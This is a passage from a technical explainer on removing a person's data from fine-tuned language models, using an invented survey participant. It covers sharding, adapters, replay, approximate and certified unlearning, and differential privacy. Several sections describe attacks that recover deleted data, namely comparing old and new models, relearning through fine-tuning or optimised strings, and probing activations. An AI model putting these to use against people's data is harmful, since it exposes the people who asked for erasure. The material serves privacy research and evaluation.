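$$20\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{20}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 12.8$$

If the university handles these requests together, sharding reduces retraining from 980 people's answers to about 620, a saving of only about a third. Sharding helps far more if the university has to act on each request separately, because it would train on about 970 people's answers in total, compared with almost 19,800 for 20 full retrainings. With 60 requests in one batch, about 19 of the 20 shards are affected, so sharding saves almost nothing. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time once requests exceed about three times the number of shards.

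The researchers have to put all of a participant's answers in the same shard. If they assigned answers to shards at random, participant 417's 60 answers would fall into about 19 of the 20 shards, and a single withdrawal would require almost a full retraining.

Sharding can also make a model less accurate, because each part learns from less data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues retrained 4.63 times faster on shopping records and 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, they retrained only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy (how often the right answer is among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model kept the loss in top-five accuracy under one point in a test with ten shards on a different image task. Fine-tuning a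 language model also starts from a pretrained model, so the loss may be modest for common views.

Small groups are likely to lose more. If the researchers assign the 20 members of 417's religious group at random, about seven shards will contain no members, and most of the others will contain only one or two. Putting all 20 in one shard lets its adapter learn what they have in common, but the other 19 adapters can then outvote it. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping people who are likely to ask for deletion, and warn that this could make predictions less fair. For value data, this grouping could also mean sorting people by religion.

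Storing 20 adapters takes little space, but running them all takes about 20 times as much computation per answer. That is tolerable for a one-letter survey answer but a heavy load for a long chatbot reply. The adapters may also expose people more before anyone asks for deletion. 417's answers make up 0.1% of the dataset but 2% of one shard, and anyone who downloads the adapters can query the one trained on that shard separately.

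### Newer sharded systems

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues adapted sharding to language models in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024). They train different layers of an adapter on successive slices of a shard, so that each layer depends only on its own slice and earlier ones. When somebody withdraws, the developer switches off the layers that depend on that person's slice. This works badly if the person's data is in the first slice, because every layer depends on it. The researchers therefore train several versions with the slices in different orders, and keep using the version that loses the fewest layers.

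The method had little effect on general ability. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights scored 43.3% on a broad knowledge test after ordinary fine-tuning, and the layered version scored 43.6%. The layered version did worse on a test of truthfulness, at 43.0% against 46.3%. Over 1,000 deletion requests, SISA spent 2.8 times as long on deletion as this system, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long, but Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured this on image classification.

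Switching off layers lets the university stop using 417's data within minutes. But with four slices per shard, it also switches off what the model learned from about a dozen other people. The remaining model contains nothing from 417, but it differs from the one that training without 417 would have produced, so it is best used only until the researchers retrain.

*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid most retraining by storing part of a predictor as sums, from which a developer can subtract one record. On tasks with few possible answers, the expected deletion time was 4 to 483 times shorter than with SISA. Accuracy was within two points of SISA's on 11 of 15 image, text and table datasets. Researchers who only want to predict lettered survey answers could consider such a predictor, but it doesn't replace a model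 that writes text.

### An adapter for each person

If a system gives each user a separate adapter, deletion needs no retraining. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a design, tested on two small language models, in which all users share a fixed base model and four adapters for subjects such as coding and security. Each user also has a private folder of 2 to 5 megabytes that holds a small adapter, vectors that adjust the style of replies, and a vector that changes how much the system relies on each shared adapter. To forget a user, the developer deletes the folder.

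The researchers compared the system's outputs without a folder to those of the unpersonalised system, and they matched in 82% of cases for one model and 89% for the other. The system runs the same weights in both cases and only the random choice of words differs, so the mismatches don't indicate incomplete deletion. The rates fell to 24% and 17% with the strictest matching threshold and rose to 97% and 99% with the loosest. The guarantee of removal comes from keeping users' data out of the shared weights, so it ends if the developer later trains those weights on users' chats.

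Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their design limits how deeply a system can adapt to a user. They tested four invented profiles and counted style keywords, so they didn't measure how well such a folder would capture someone's moral outlook. A folder also keeps everything the system has learned about a user in one place, and a thief could load it into a copy of the same open base model. Developers can't add the design to a model that has already absorbed users' data.

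The adapters must also be trained independently. *Who Taught the Robot That?*, a 2026 robotics paper, describes a robot arm with a separate adapter for each user, each trained while the others were active. Deleting one adapter reduced the robot's success rate to 2%, because the others had adjusted to it during training. They still reflected the deleted adapter's influence, so the removal would not have been exact even if the robot had kept working.

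Separate adapters suit an assistant that serves known users, but not a model that predicts how people in general would answer. An adapter trained only on participant 417's answers contains no information about the other 999 participants. The researchers could train one adapter for participant 417's whole religious group and retrain only that adapter when a member leaves. But participant 417 would contribute 5% of its data, and everyone would know which group the adapter describes.

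### Merging and subtracting

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, combine separate training with a single shared model. They fine-tune the base model separately on each person's data, add all the resulting weight changes together and discard the individual models. To remove 417, they would repeat 417's short training run and subtract its result:

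$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{merged}} - (\theta_{417} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Removing 500 people one at a time this way takes about 500 short runs. Ordinary retraining would train again on everyone who remains after each request, which adds up to about 125,000 people's data, counting repeats. The subtraction is exact only if the repeated run reproduces the original weights, so the developer must keep the same software and hardware. The developer must also keep person 417's answers until the subtraction is finished.

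Adding up many people's changes can ruin the result, because the changes interfere with each other. Merging 200 models, each trained on questions about a different invented author, produced a model that did no better than one without fine-tuning. Storing a mask for each person restored accuracy. The mask selects the weights that matter for that person and takes up 1/32 as much space as the weights it covers, so masks for 500 people need about 16 times the space of the model. For anyone without a mask, the system uses the weak merged model, which makes the method a poor choice for the invented study.

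### Replaying a recorded run

Abdullah X tested whether a developer can repeat a training run so precisely that the only difference is the missing data. The developer must prepare for this before the original run by recording:

- the identifiers of the examples in each small batch, in order;
- the random seed, learning rate and step number for each batch;
- checkpoints that include the training program's internal state as well as the weights;
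- the exact software, hardware and settings.

After a deletion request, the developer makes a copy of the dataset without the deleted rows and returns to the last checkpoint before any of them was used. The developer then replays the run from there, replacing each deleted row with a dummy example that has no effect on the weights.

Abdullah X tested this on Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights and on the Llama model. In each case, the replay exactly matched a second run that ignored the same examples but still had them in storage, and for the larger Pythia model, all 2,775,208,960 stored values were identical. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have affected both. The tests all ran on a single graphics processor, whereas large developers use many at once, which makes exact repetition harder.

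Replay saves little time when the deleted examples are scattered through the run. If m deleted examples appear at random points in a single pass, about m/(m + 1) of the run must be repeated on average. For 417's 60 answers, that is 98%, and with three passes it is over 99%. Replaying the larger Pythia run without a random 5% of its data took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original.

Replay is more useful as evidence, because an auditor can check each step. But even an exact match depends on how the developer defines training without the deleted data. When Abdullah X closed the gaps between the remaining examples instead of filling them with dummies, the smaller Pythia model had different weights. Both definitions are reasonable, so a developer should say in advance which one it will use.

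The table compares the main costs for the invented study. All figures are approximate and illustrative.

| Method | Data to retrain for 417 | Data to retrain for 20 people in one batch | Adapters stored | Adapters run per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the fine-tuning | All that remains | All that remains | 1 | 1 |
| 20 shards | 5% | 62% | 20 | 20 |
| One adapter per person | None | None | 1,000 | 1 |
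| Merge and subtract | 0.1% | 2% | 1, plus any masks | 1 |
| Replay | Over 99% | Almost all | 1, plus checkpoints | 1 |

For a study this small, the researchers should repeat the fine-tuning once a month. This takes a few hours of computing and doesn't weaken what the model learns about small groups. Sharding makes more sense for a company that has a much larger dataset, receives removal requests every day and wants to act on each one immediately.

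### Reward models, synthetic data and the base model

Retraining a model does not change anything that developers have already built from it. Suppose the researchers had used 417's choices between chatbot replies to train a reward model, and then used its scores to train a chatbot. Retraining the reward model without those choices would leave the chatbot as it was. To remove 417's influence exactly, the researchers would also have to retrain the chatbot with the new scores.

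Synthetic data causes the same problem on a larger scale. If the researchers have all 20 shard adapters vote on 100,000 invented survey answers, 417's data may have affected any of those answers. Exact removal then means generating the whole set again and retraining every model that used it, so sharding no longer reduces the work. Xu and colleagues recommend tracking such dependencies across the whole system. Developers should start tracking them before the first removal request, because they may not be able to reconstruct the links later.

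These methods may leave personal data in the base model. Kuo and colleagues state that their method can't remove data from a model trained another way, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that requests concern only the fine-tuning data. If 417 once wrote about their faith on a public blog, the base model may have learned about it before the study began. The researchers could then remove all of 417's survey answers, and the model could still reveal 417's religion. They can test the base model for this, but only its developer could retrain it, which would be extremely expensive.

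### Old copies and sensitive logs

Publishing the corrected model can make things worse for 417 if people still have the old one. Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker with both versions can recover more deleted text than an attacker with only the old version. The attack exaggerates the difference between their predictions:

$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}})$$

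Here w is a number greater than 1, and the attacker rescales the results to add up to 100%. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage. Using only the old version of Phi-1.5, a small language model, the attacker completed 10.1% of the passages exactly. Using both versions raised this to 22.4%. For the Llama model, the rate rose from 38.4% to 43.8%. In most tests, the researchers had deleted a tenth of the data, far more than one participant's share.

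On the yes-or-no question where 417 disagrees with the group, the old model gives 417's answer 40% of the time and the new one 5%, so someone with either model alone would guess wrong. With w = 2, the formula gives 417's real answer a probability of 89% (all three figures are illustrative). In practice, random differences between the two training runs would make the comparison less reliable. Replay removes most of that randomness, so it might make the attack easier.

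*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) reports that SISA weakened an earlier attack of this kind, probably because combining several models dilutes the effect of a single record. That protection depends on keeping the separate parts private. If the university publishes all 20 adapters and later replaces one, anyone can see which one changed and compare its two versions. The university could avoid most of this risk by never releasing the weights, but users of a hosted model can still save its predicted probabilities before a deletion and compare them with those it gives afterward.

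The records that make exact removal possible may contain sensitive data. A replay log lists participant numbers in training order, and a sharding system keeps a table of which shard each person was in. If one shard holds only members of a religious group, the table reveals their religion. Abdullah X suggests replacing identifiers with pseudonyms that only a holder of a secret key can link to people. After removing participant 417, the university should also delete the checkpoints that include 417's answers, the entry in the shard table and any mask. To document the removal, it can keep the date, the training code and a digital fingerprint of the new dataset without recording what 417 believes.

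## Approximate unlearning and how well it removes a person's views

A developer whose training run takes months can't retrain the model from scratch whenever somebody asks for erasure. The usual alternative is approximate unlearning, in which the developer changes the finished model's weights in a short extra training run so that the model behaves roughly as if it had never trained on the deleted data.

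Most of these methods minimise a sum of terms, which Xu and colleagues write in a general form:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda_r L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \gamma\, \Omega(\theta, \theta_{\text{old}})$$

The first term gets smaller as the model forgets the deleted data. The second gets larger if the model becomes worse at what it should keep, and the optional third term penalises moving far from the old weights. The factors λ and γ control how much each term counts. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

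### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Fine-tuning raised the probability of 417's answers, so the developer now lowers it by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_u}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here D_u is everything 417 contributed, x is a prompt, y is the answer 417 gave, and π_θ is the probability that the model gives that answer. This loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm of the probability falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability even after the model has forgotten the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model quickly loses its other abilities and starts to write gibberish. Developers can stop training early, but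 the researchers found no clear pattern in when to stop.

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts DPO, which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. NPO treats the answer to be forgotten as a rejected reply and leaves out the chosen one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_u}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

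π_old is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. This loss can't fall below zero. Each update also pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{old}}^{\beta}}$$

With β = 1, the weight starts at 1. It drops to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. Training therefore has less effect on answers the model has already forgotten. For a simple type of classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

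Developers usually combine either method with a retain term that protects the model's other abilities. This term can train the model as usual on the remaining people's data, or penalize changes to its predictions on that data. In the NPO experiments, the retain term also improved forgetting, which surprised the researchers. They suspect the retain term preserves normal sentence patterns while the forget term removes the facts. Forgetting improved when the retain term's weight was raised from 0 to 2, but got worse when it was raised further to 5.

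### Disturbing internal representations

Other methods act inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer passes on long lists of numbers called activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to produce useless activations for the text it should forget:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x)\right\|^2$$

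h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, and D_r is the data to keep. The first term replaces the meaning of the deleted text with noise, and the second keeps the activations for other text as they were.

This works best when the two kinds of text look different, as articles on virology differ from articles on cooking. 417's prompts contain the same survey questions as everyone else's, and 417's profile is close to those of the other 19 group members. The model would have to treat one profile as noise while responding normally to others that are nearly identical.

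*SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods by Ren and colleagues, classes this family as suppression, because the model may still encode the data after it stops showing it. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan and Fore, 2026), which studied a related question, shows how a model can encode a view that its answers don't reveal. One model's advice on contested questions followed the user's political lean almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier that read its activations could identify the side the model itself took with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. That position was the model's own and not a participant's, but someone who has a model's weights could use the same technique to look for answers that the model no longer gives.

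### Certified unlearning

None of these methods comes with a guarantee. Certified unlearning provides one, in the form of a limit on how different the unlearned model can be from one that never used the data. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use a definition that requires, for every set O of possible results,

$$P(U \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(R \in O) + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P(R \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(U \in O) + \delta$$

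U is the unlearned model, and R is the result of a comparison procedure that had no access to the deleted data. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an outcome that has a 10% probability under R has a probability of at most about 27% under U. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 11%. The guarantee covers every test of U, including attacks not yet invented.

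Earlier guarantees depended on assumptions that language models don't meet. Many required a convex loss, which has a single valley. Later methods dropped this requirement but still needed a smooth loss. Most of them also required the developer to know how smooth the loss is, and one assumed that only one best model exists. If the assumptions are false, the developer can still run the procedure, but the guarantee no longer holds.

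Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the loss by adding noise. The developer first shrinks the weights if their length exceeds a limit C, then fine-tunes the model on the remaining data. The developer limits the size of each update and adds random noise after it, which gradually obscures the deleted data's influence. The guarantee is relative to the same noisy procedure applied to a model that never trained on the deleted data. It therefore protects privacy but not quality, since both models could be equally bad.

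The amount of noise is the main difficulty. The simplest version adds it all at once, with a standard deviation for each weight of

$$\sigma = \frac{C\sqrt{8\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, this is nearly ten times C. The noise on each weight would be far larger than all the weights taken together. Spreading the noise over many updates reduces the amount needed per update, but the damage can still be severe. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reports that noisy fine-tuning cut a small image classifier's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 further training steps did not restore it. The paper proposes applying noisy fine-tuning to one block of weights at a time, which avoids much of the loss and keeps the guarantee.

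Adapters may be the best place to try this on language models. The base model was not trained on respondent 417's survey answers, so the researchers would need to add noise only to the adapter, which has far fewer weights.

*Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) explains that later fine-tuning can't weaken a certificate, as long as the fine-tuning doesn't use the deleted data. The same logic applies to compression. But the certificate covers only the new model, so it doesn't protect 417 from someone who kept the old one.

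### How researchers measure forgetting

Without a certificate, researchers have to test whether unlearning has worked. The natural test is to compare the model with one retrained without the deleted data, and TOFU, a 2024 benchmark, makes this easy. It has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, apply an unlearning method to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. Because the authors are invented, the base model's training data can't have included them.

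TOFU's measures include the truth ratio, which compares the probability of false answers with that of the correct one. A statistical test then checks whether the ratios from the unlearned and retrained models follow the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. By that standard, NPO with a retain term was the only method they tested that could make a model forget 10% of the authors and keep most of its other abilities. But a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. The smallest task covers two authors and 40 questions, so the test could miss a large difference there.

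MUSE, also from 2024, uses news articles and books and checks six things at once. Researchers test whether the model still reproduces the deleted text, answers questions about it or reveals that it was in the training data. They also test whether the model keeps its other knowledge, and whether the method can handle large deletions and repeated requests. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the formula for its privacy score:

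$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

AUC measures how well a membership test distinguishes deleted texts from texts the model was not trained on. A positive score means that unlearning removed too little, and a negative score means that it removed too much. In the negative case, the model assigns the deleted texts a lower probability than texts it was not trained on, which also allows the test to identify them.

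Newer tests are less encouraging than the early results for NPO. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven methods on TOFU and MUSE, and none met all four of their criteria. A method had to forget the chosen data, keep other knowledge, hide from outsiders which data it had removed, and let the developer show that the removal had affected that data in particular. The table gives their verdicts on five methods for TOFU's task of forgetting 10% of the authors.

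| Method | Forgets | Keeps other knowledge | Hides what it removed | Developer can show removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | No | Partly | No |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| NPO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RMU | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The experiment closest to the invented study is by Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*. They trained adapters for small language models on 1,000 texts and tried to remove 200 of them. To pass, an unlearned model had to meet these conditions in the same run:

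- A membership test has an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, close to guessing.
- The error on the deleted texts rises at least half as much as it does with retraining.
- The error on the kept texts changes by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by no more than 10%.

The researchers tested gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to imitate the original only on the kept data. No setting of any method passed on the benchmark where they could judge the methods fairly. Some models that unlearning had badly damaged would have passed on the membership test alone. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and they deleted a fifth of the data, compared with 0.1% for participant 417. Removing one person's data may damage the model less, but it is also harder to verify.

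Membership tests can also fail a model that was never trained on the deleted texts. On a second benchmark, a model retrained without them scored an AUC of 0.122, far from the expected 0.5, probably because the comparison texts were of a different kind. In one case where Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison texts with ones more like the deleted texts, the score moved from 0.257 to 0.523. To test for 417's answers, the university would therefore need answers from people in the same religious group who did not take part, such as 417's cousin. A very small group may not have enough such people.

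### Forgotten material that comes back

Even a model that passes every test can start to reveal deleted material again after a routine change. People often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it can run on a cheaper computer. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.234 to 0.241. If compression rounds weights to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.2 and the change is lost. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes this as a weakness of many methods. Someone who downloads the university's model and compresses it could undo the unlearning without meaning to.

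Some newer methods resist compression better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a test on MUSE in which compression reduced each weight to four bits. The test scored how well the model could reproduce text and answer questions, with lower scores meaning better forgetting. For books, neither score rose after compression. For news, the score for reproducing text rose from 1.1 to 5.8, and the score for answering questions rose from 19.4 to 28.8.

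Further training can also restore unlearned material. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment that used RMU to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Accuracy on a four-option test fell to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Other researchers then trained the model on just five examples of material it was supposed to keep, and accuracy rose to 62.4%, almost the 64.4% from before unlearning. Five examples could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

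But Feng and colleagues argue that such tests can teach a model the knowledge they are meant to detect. Phi-1.5 had not been trained on the TOFU authors. When the researchers trained it on questions about some of these authors, it also improved on questions about the others. The authors are invented, so the model must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written.

They raise a similar objection to attacks that use an optimised string of text. One such string, 100 tokens long, raised accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 four-option questions. Encoding that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, and the string could hold about 1,500, so it might have contained the answers. This calculation shows only that it was possible, and the attackers had used fewer than ten questions to find the string. In a more direct test, Feng and colleagues optimised a string on a copy of a Llama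 model that had memorised the test. Adding the string to questions for the original model raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The test format also matters. An optimised string produced 53.9% accuracy when the researchers checked which letter the model gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. Testing only one format could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion. The university's model gives lettered answers, so the researchers should test letters first, and also ask the model to explain 417's views in words.

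The university could address the objection about teaching by giving the same further training to a model retrained without 417's data. If both models then gave 417's answers equally often, the further training had supplied the information. If only the unlearned model gave them, unlearning had suppressed the answers without removing them.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Some disagreement about whether unlearning works arises because people use the word for two different aims. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing data's influence on a model from suppressing what the model can output. They argue that neither achieves the other, since a model that refuses to answer may still contain the data, and retraining without the data may not stop a model from producing something similar.

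Bogen and colleagues' example of the second problem resembles the case of participant 417. In it, a developer retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the data of similar people. A user then gives the model some public details about that person, and it correctly infers something about their health. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, and they want policymakers to set realistic expectations for developers' best efforts.

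Participant 417's erasure request calls for removal, so suppression alone would not satisfy it. By that standard, the best recent results look weaker. Tiwary and colleagues propose an addition to existing methods that improved their average scores on all four criteria. The average scores for forgetting and for keeping other knowledge rose from about 0.75 to about 0.90, and outsiders found it much harder to detect which data had been removed. However, the system still uses the old model to draft each answer. If the old model assigns a draft a much higher probability than the unlearned model does, the system discards the draft and tries again without the words in it.

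This could work well for a company that wants its chatbot to stop discussing something. But the company has to keep the old model, which was trained on the deleted data, and use it for every answer. The university could hardly tell 417 that their answers were gone while it was still using that model. It also couldn't release the system, because anyone who downloaded it could run the old model alone. On a yes-or-no question, discarding "yes" leaves only "no", so a user who knew how the system worked could infer what it was hiding.

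Other recent methods reduce the damage to the rest of the model. *ALTER* (2026) describes a method that uses specially structured adapters to confine unlearning to particular tokens. The method preserved over 90% of the model's usefulness, compared with 47.8% to 83.6% for the methods it was tested against. But a high usefulness score doesn't show whether someone could still recover the deleted data.

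### What the model should cease to know about 417

An invented author's birthplace is supported only by the training data about that author, but a person's beliefs may also be supported by data from other people who share them. On the euthanasia question, retraining without 417 would lower the probability of 417's answer from 70% to 62%, so unlearning should lower it by 8 percentage points and no more. On the question where 417 disagrees with the group, unlearning should lower the probability from 40% to 5%. All figures about 417 and the group are illustrative.

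Gradient ascent and NPO have no such stopping point, because both train the model to make the answer as unlikely as possible. If they lowered the probability of the euthanasia answer to 10%, the model would give the opposite answer 90% of the time for 417's profile, while still giving the usual answer for similar profiles. A neighbour who noticed the difference could guess that someone with this profile had asked for erasure, and could reverse the new answer to recover the original. Overshooting matters much less for the dissenting answer, because its target probability is already close to zero. These methods are therefore better suited to removing 417's unusual views than the ones 417 shares with the group.

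Member 417's views are also spread over 60 answers. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) consider it much harder to forget everything about a person or other entity than to forget individual texts, because the model must also handle the links between that entity and others. Suppose 45 of member 417's answers match the group's majority view and 15 do not. The forget term makes all 60 answers less likely, but the retain term uses the other members' data to make the 45 more likely again.

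Choosing which weights to change runs into the same problem. Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, give each weight a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|g_{\text{forget}}|}{|g_{\text{retain}}| + \epsilon}$$

The two values of g measure how strongly the weight affects the error on the deleted data and on the kept data, and ε is a small number that keeps the score stable. The researchers add noise to the highest-scoring weights, then unlearn by changing only those. A weight that captures what the whole religious group believes would get a low score, because the other 19 members' answers also depend on it. The method would mostly change weights that matter for 417's disagreements with the group, if the model has any. That is roughly what it should do, but the answers 417 shares with the group would keep some of their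 influence.

A more suitable approach would train the model towards a chosen set of probabilities instead of only away from an answer, using methods that Qiu and colleagues describe. For the euthanasia question, the researchers could base these probabilities on the other group members' answers. If 12 of the 19 agreed with 417, the target probability for 417's answer would be about 63%, very close to what retraining would produce. Targets based on only 19 people are rough, and the researchers would have to check the method against retrained models before relying on it.

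*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) describes erasing the political dimension from a model's internal representations of prompts, using 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 others on taboo subjects. If the erasure succeeds, a simple classifier can tell the two kinds of prompt apart no better than chance. This method removes a subject for everybody, whereas 417 wants one person's views removed. If the university erased religion this way, its model could no longer do the job it was built for.

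### Rare data and the people who remain

Tests that delete randomly chosen records can hide the risk to people with unusual data. Wei and colleagues examined this with emails from the energy company Enron, where one Houston area code appears 135,307 times and the rarest code appears once. They fine-tuned models on emails containing phone numbers and then tried to unlearn 1% of the emails. In a second version, they changed only the area codes in those emails to the rarest one. They also tested real emails with rare codes.

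Across two models, three datasets and several unlearning methods, rare data leaked at least 20% more in most cases. For example, before unlearning on GPT-2, one version of the PrivLeak score was 0.300 for random emails and 0.447 for the same emails with the rare code. After gradient ascent, the scores were 0.151 and 0.242. Much of the gap therefore came from stronger memorization during fine-tuning, and unlearning did not close it. SCRUB did not reduce the leakage for the rare code, which scored 0.450.

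A method that adds noise during both training and unlearning gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy, but a developer has to use it from the start. A rare area code also differs from a rare belief. The area-code result applies more directly to answers that only 417 gave than to answers 417 shares with the group, because the other members' matching answers make 417's data less distinctive.

Unlearning can also affect the 19 people who stay. Their profiles are similar to 417's, so a method that lowers the probability of 417's euthanasia answer too far will probably lower it for them as well. The model might then give the group's usual answer 45% of the time instead of 64%, and so misrepresent people who took part to improve how it represents them. A retain term helps only if it includes enough of their data. In a random sample of 1,000 remaining answers, only about 19 would come from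 the group. The researchers should include many more of the group's answers, and compare the model's accuracy for the group before and after unlearning.

Even perfect removal of one person's data can make the other members' views easier to guess. If 417 was the only one of the 20 members to reject a teaching, the other 19 all gave the same answer. A model trained on their answers may predict that answer for everyone in the group, and anyone who knows that a person belongs to the group can guess that person's view with more confidence. The law does not require the university to keep 417's data to protect the others. But the university can check whether a withdrawal leaves a small group unanimous on any question and, if so, leave that question out of the group's training data.

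### Scoring the methods against an erasure request

Approximate methods are most useful when retraining is too expensive. Gulati and Wunder point out that a developer who can afford to retrain can release the retrained model, which is the better choice for the university. The developer of a much larger model could use approximate unlearning to reduce the risk until the next full training run, but should not tell people that it has erased their data. The table shows how well each method meets the requirements of an erasure request. Gradient ascent and NPO are both used with a retain term.

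| Demand | Gradient ascent and NPO | RMU | Certified noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Uncertain, even with all 60 answers in the forget term | Uncertain, and the data may remain inside the model | Yes, if the deleted set includes all 60 answers |
| Individual protection | No guarantee, and rare data tends to leak more | No guarantee | Yes, within the limits set by ε and δ |
| Resistance | Weak, since compression can undo small changes | Weak, since five examples restored most of the lost accuracy | Strong for the new weights alone |
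| Reach | Every checkpoint needs treatment and every recipient a new copy | Same | Same |
| Speed | Fast | Fast | Probably fast, but untested here on large language models |
| Proof | Needs retrained models for comparison | Needs retrained models for comparison | A mathematical guarantee, if the developer documents each step |
| Fairness to others | May distort answers for similar people | May disrupt answers for similar profiles | Noise may make the model worse for everyone |

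## Limiting what a model learns about any one person

Removing a person's data exactly from a trained model requires retraining, and approximate unlearning is hard to verify. A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what the model learns about each person from the start. The standard tool is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record or one person's data can change the probability of any training result. A developer can also keep people's views out of training, or train on data that no longer describes individuals.

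### What differential privacy promises

A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one protected unit, and for every set O of possible results,

$$P(M(D) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in O) + \delta$$

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, no result (here, a trained model) can be more than about 1.1 times as likely under one dataset as under the other. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 8 it is almost 3,000. The small number δ allows for rare results that exceed the limit, and "pure" differential privacy sets δ to zero.

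The promise still holds whatever people later do with the model, unless they go back to the original data (Zhang, 2026, *From One Query to Many*). Compressing the model therefore can't bring back 417's answers, though it can after approximate unlearning.

### Protecting an answer or a person

The protected unit can be one answer or everything a person contributed, and the same ε means very different things in the two cases. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 2% chance that participant 417 belongs to the small religious group, and then studies the released model. Under pure differential privacy,

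$$\text{odds after seeing the model} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{odds before}$$

Jiang and colleagues prove this bound for a single choice between two replies, and the same steps work for all of a person's data. With ε = 1 covering all of that data, starting odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.020, can rise to at most 0.055, a probability of about 5%.

If the researchers protect each of person 417's 60 answers separately at ε = 0.1, the total ε for that person is 6. The table gives the highest belief the observer can reach, starting from 2% or 50%. All figures are illustrative.

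| Protection | ε for the whole person | Limit from 2% | Limit from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole person at 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2% | 52% |
| Whole person at 1 | 1 | 5% | 73% |
| 60 answers at 0.1 each | 6 | 89% | 99.8% |
| Whole person at 8 | 8 | 98% | 99.97% |

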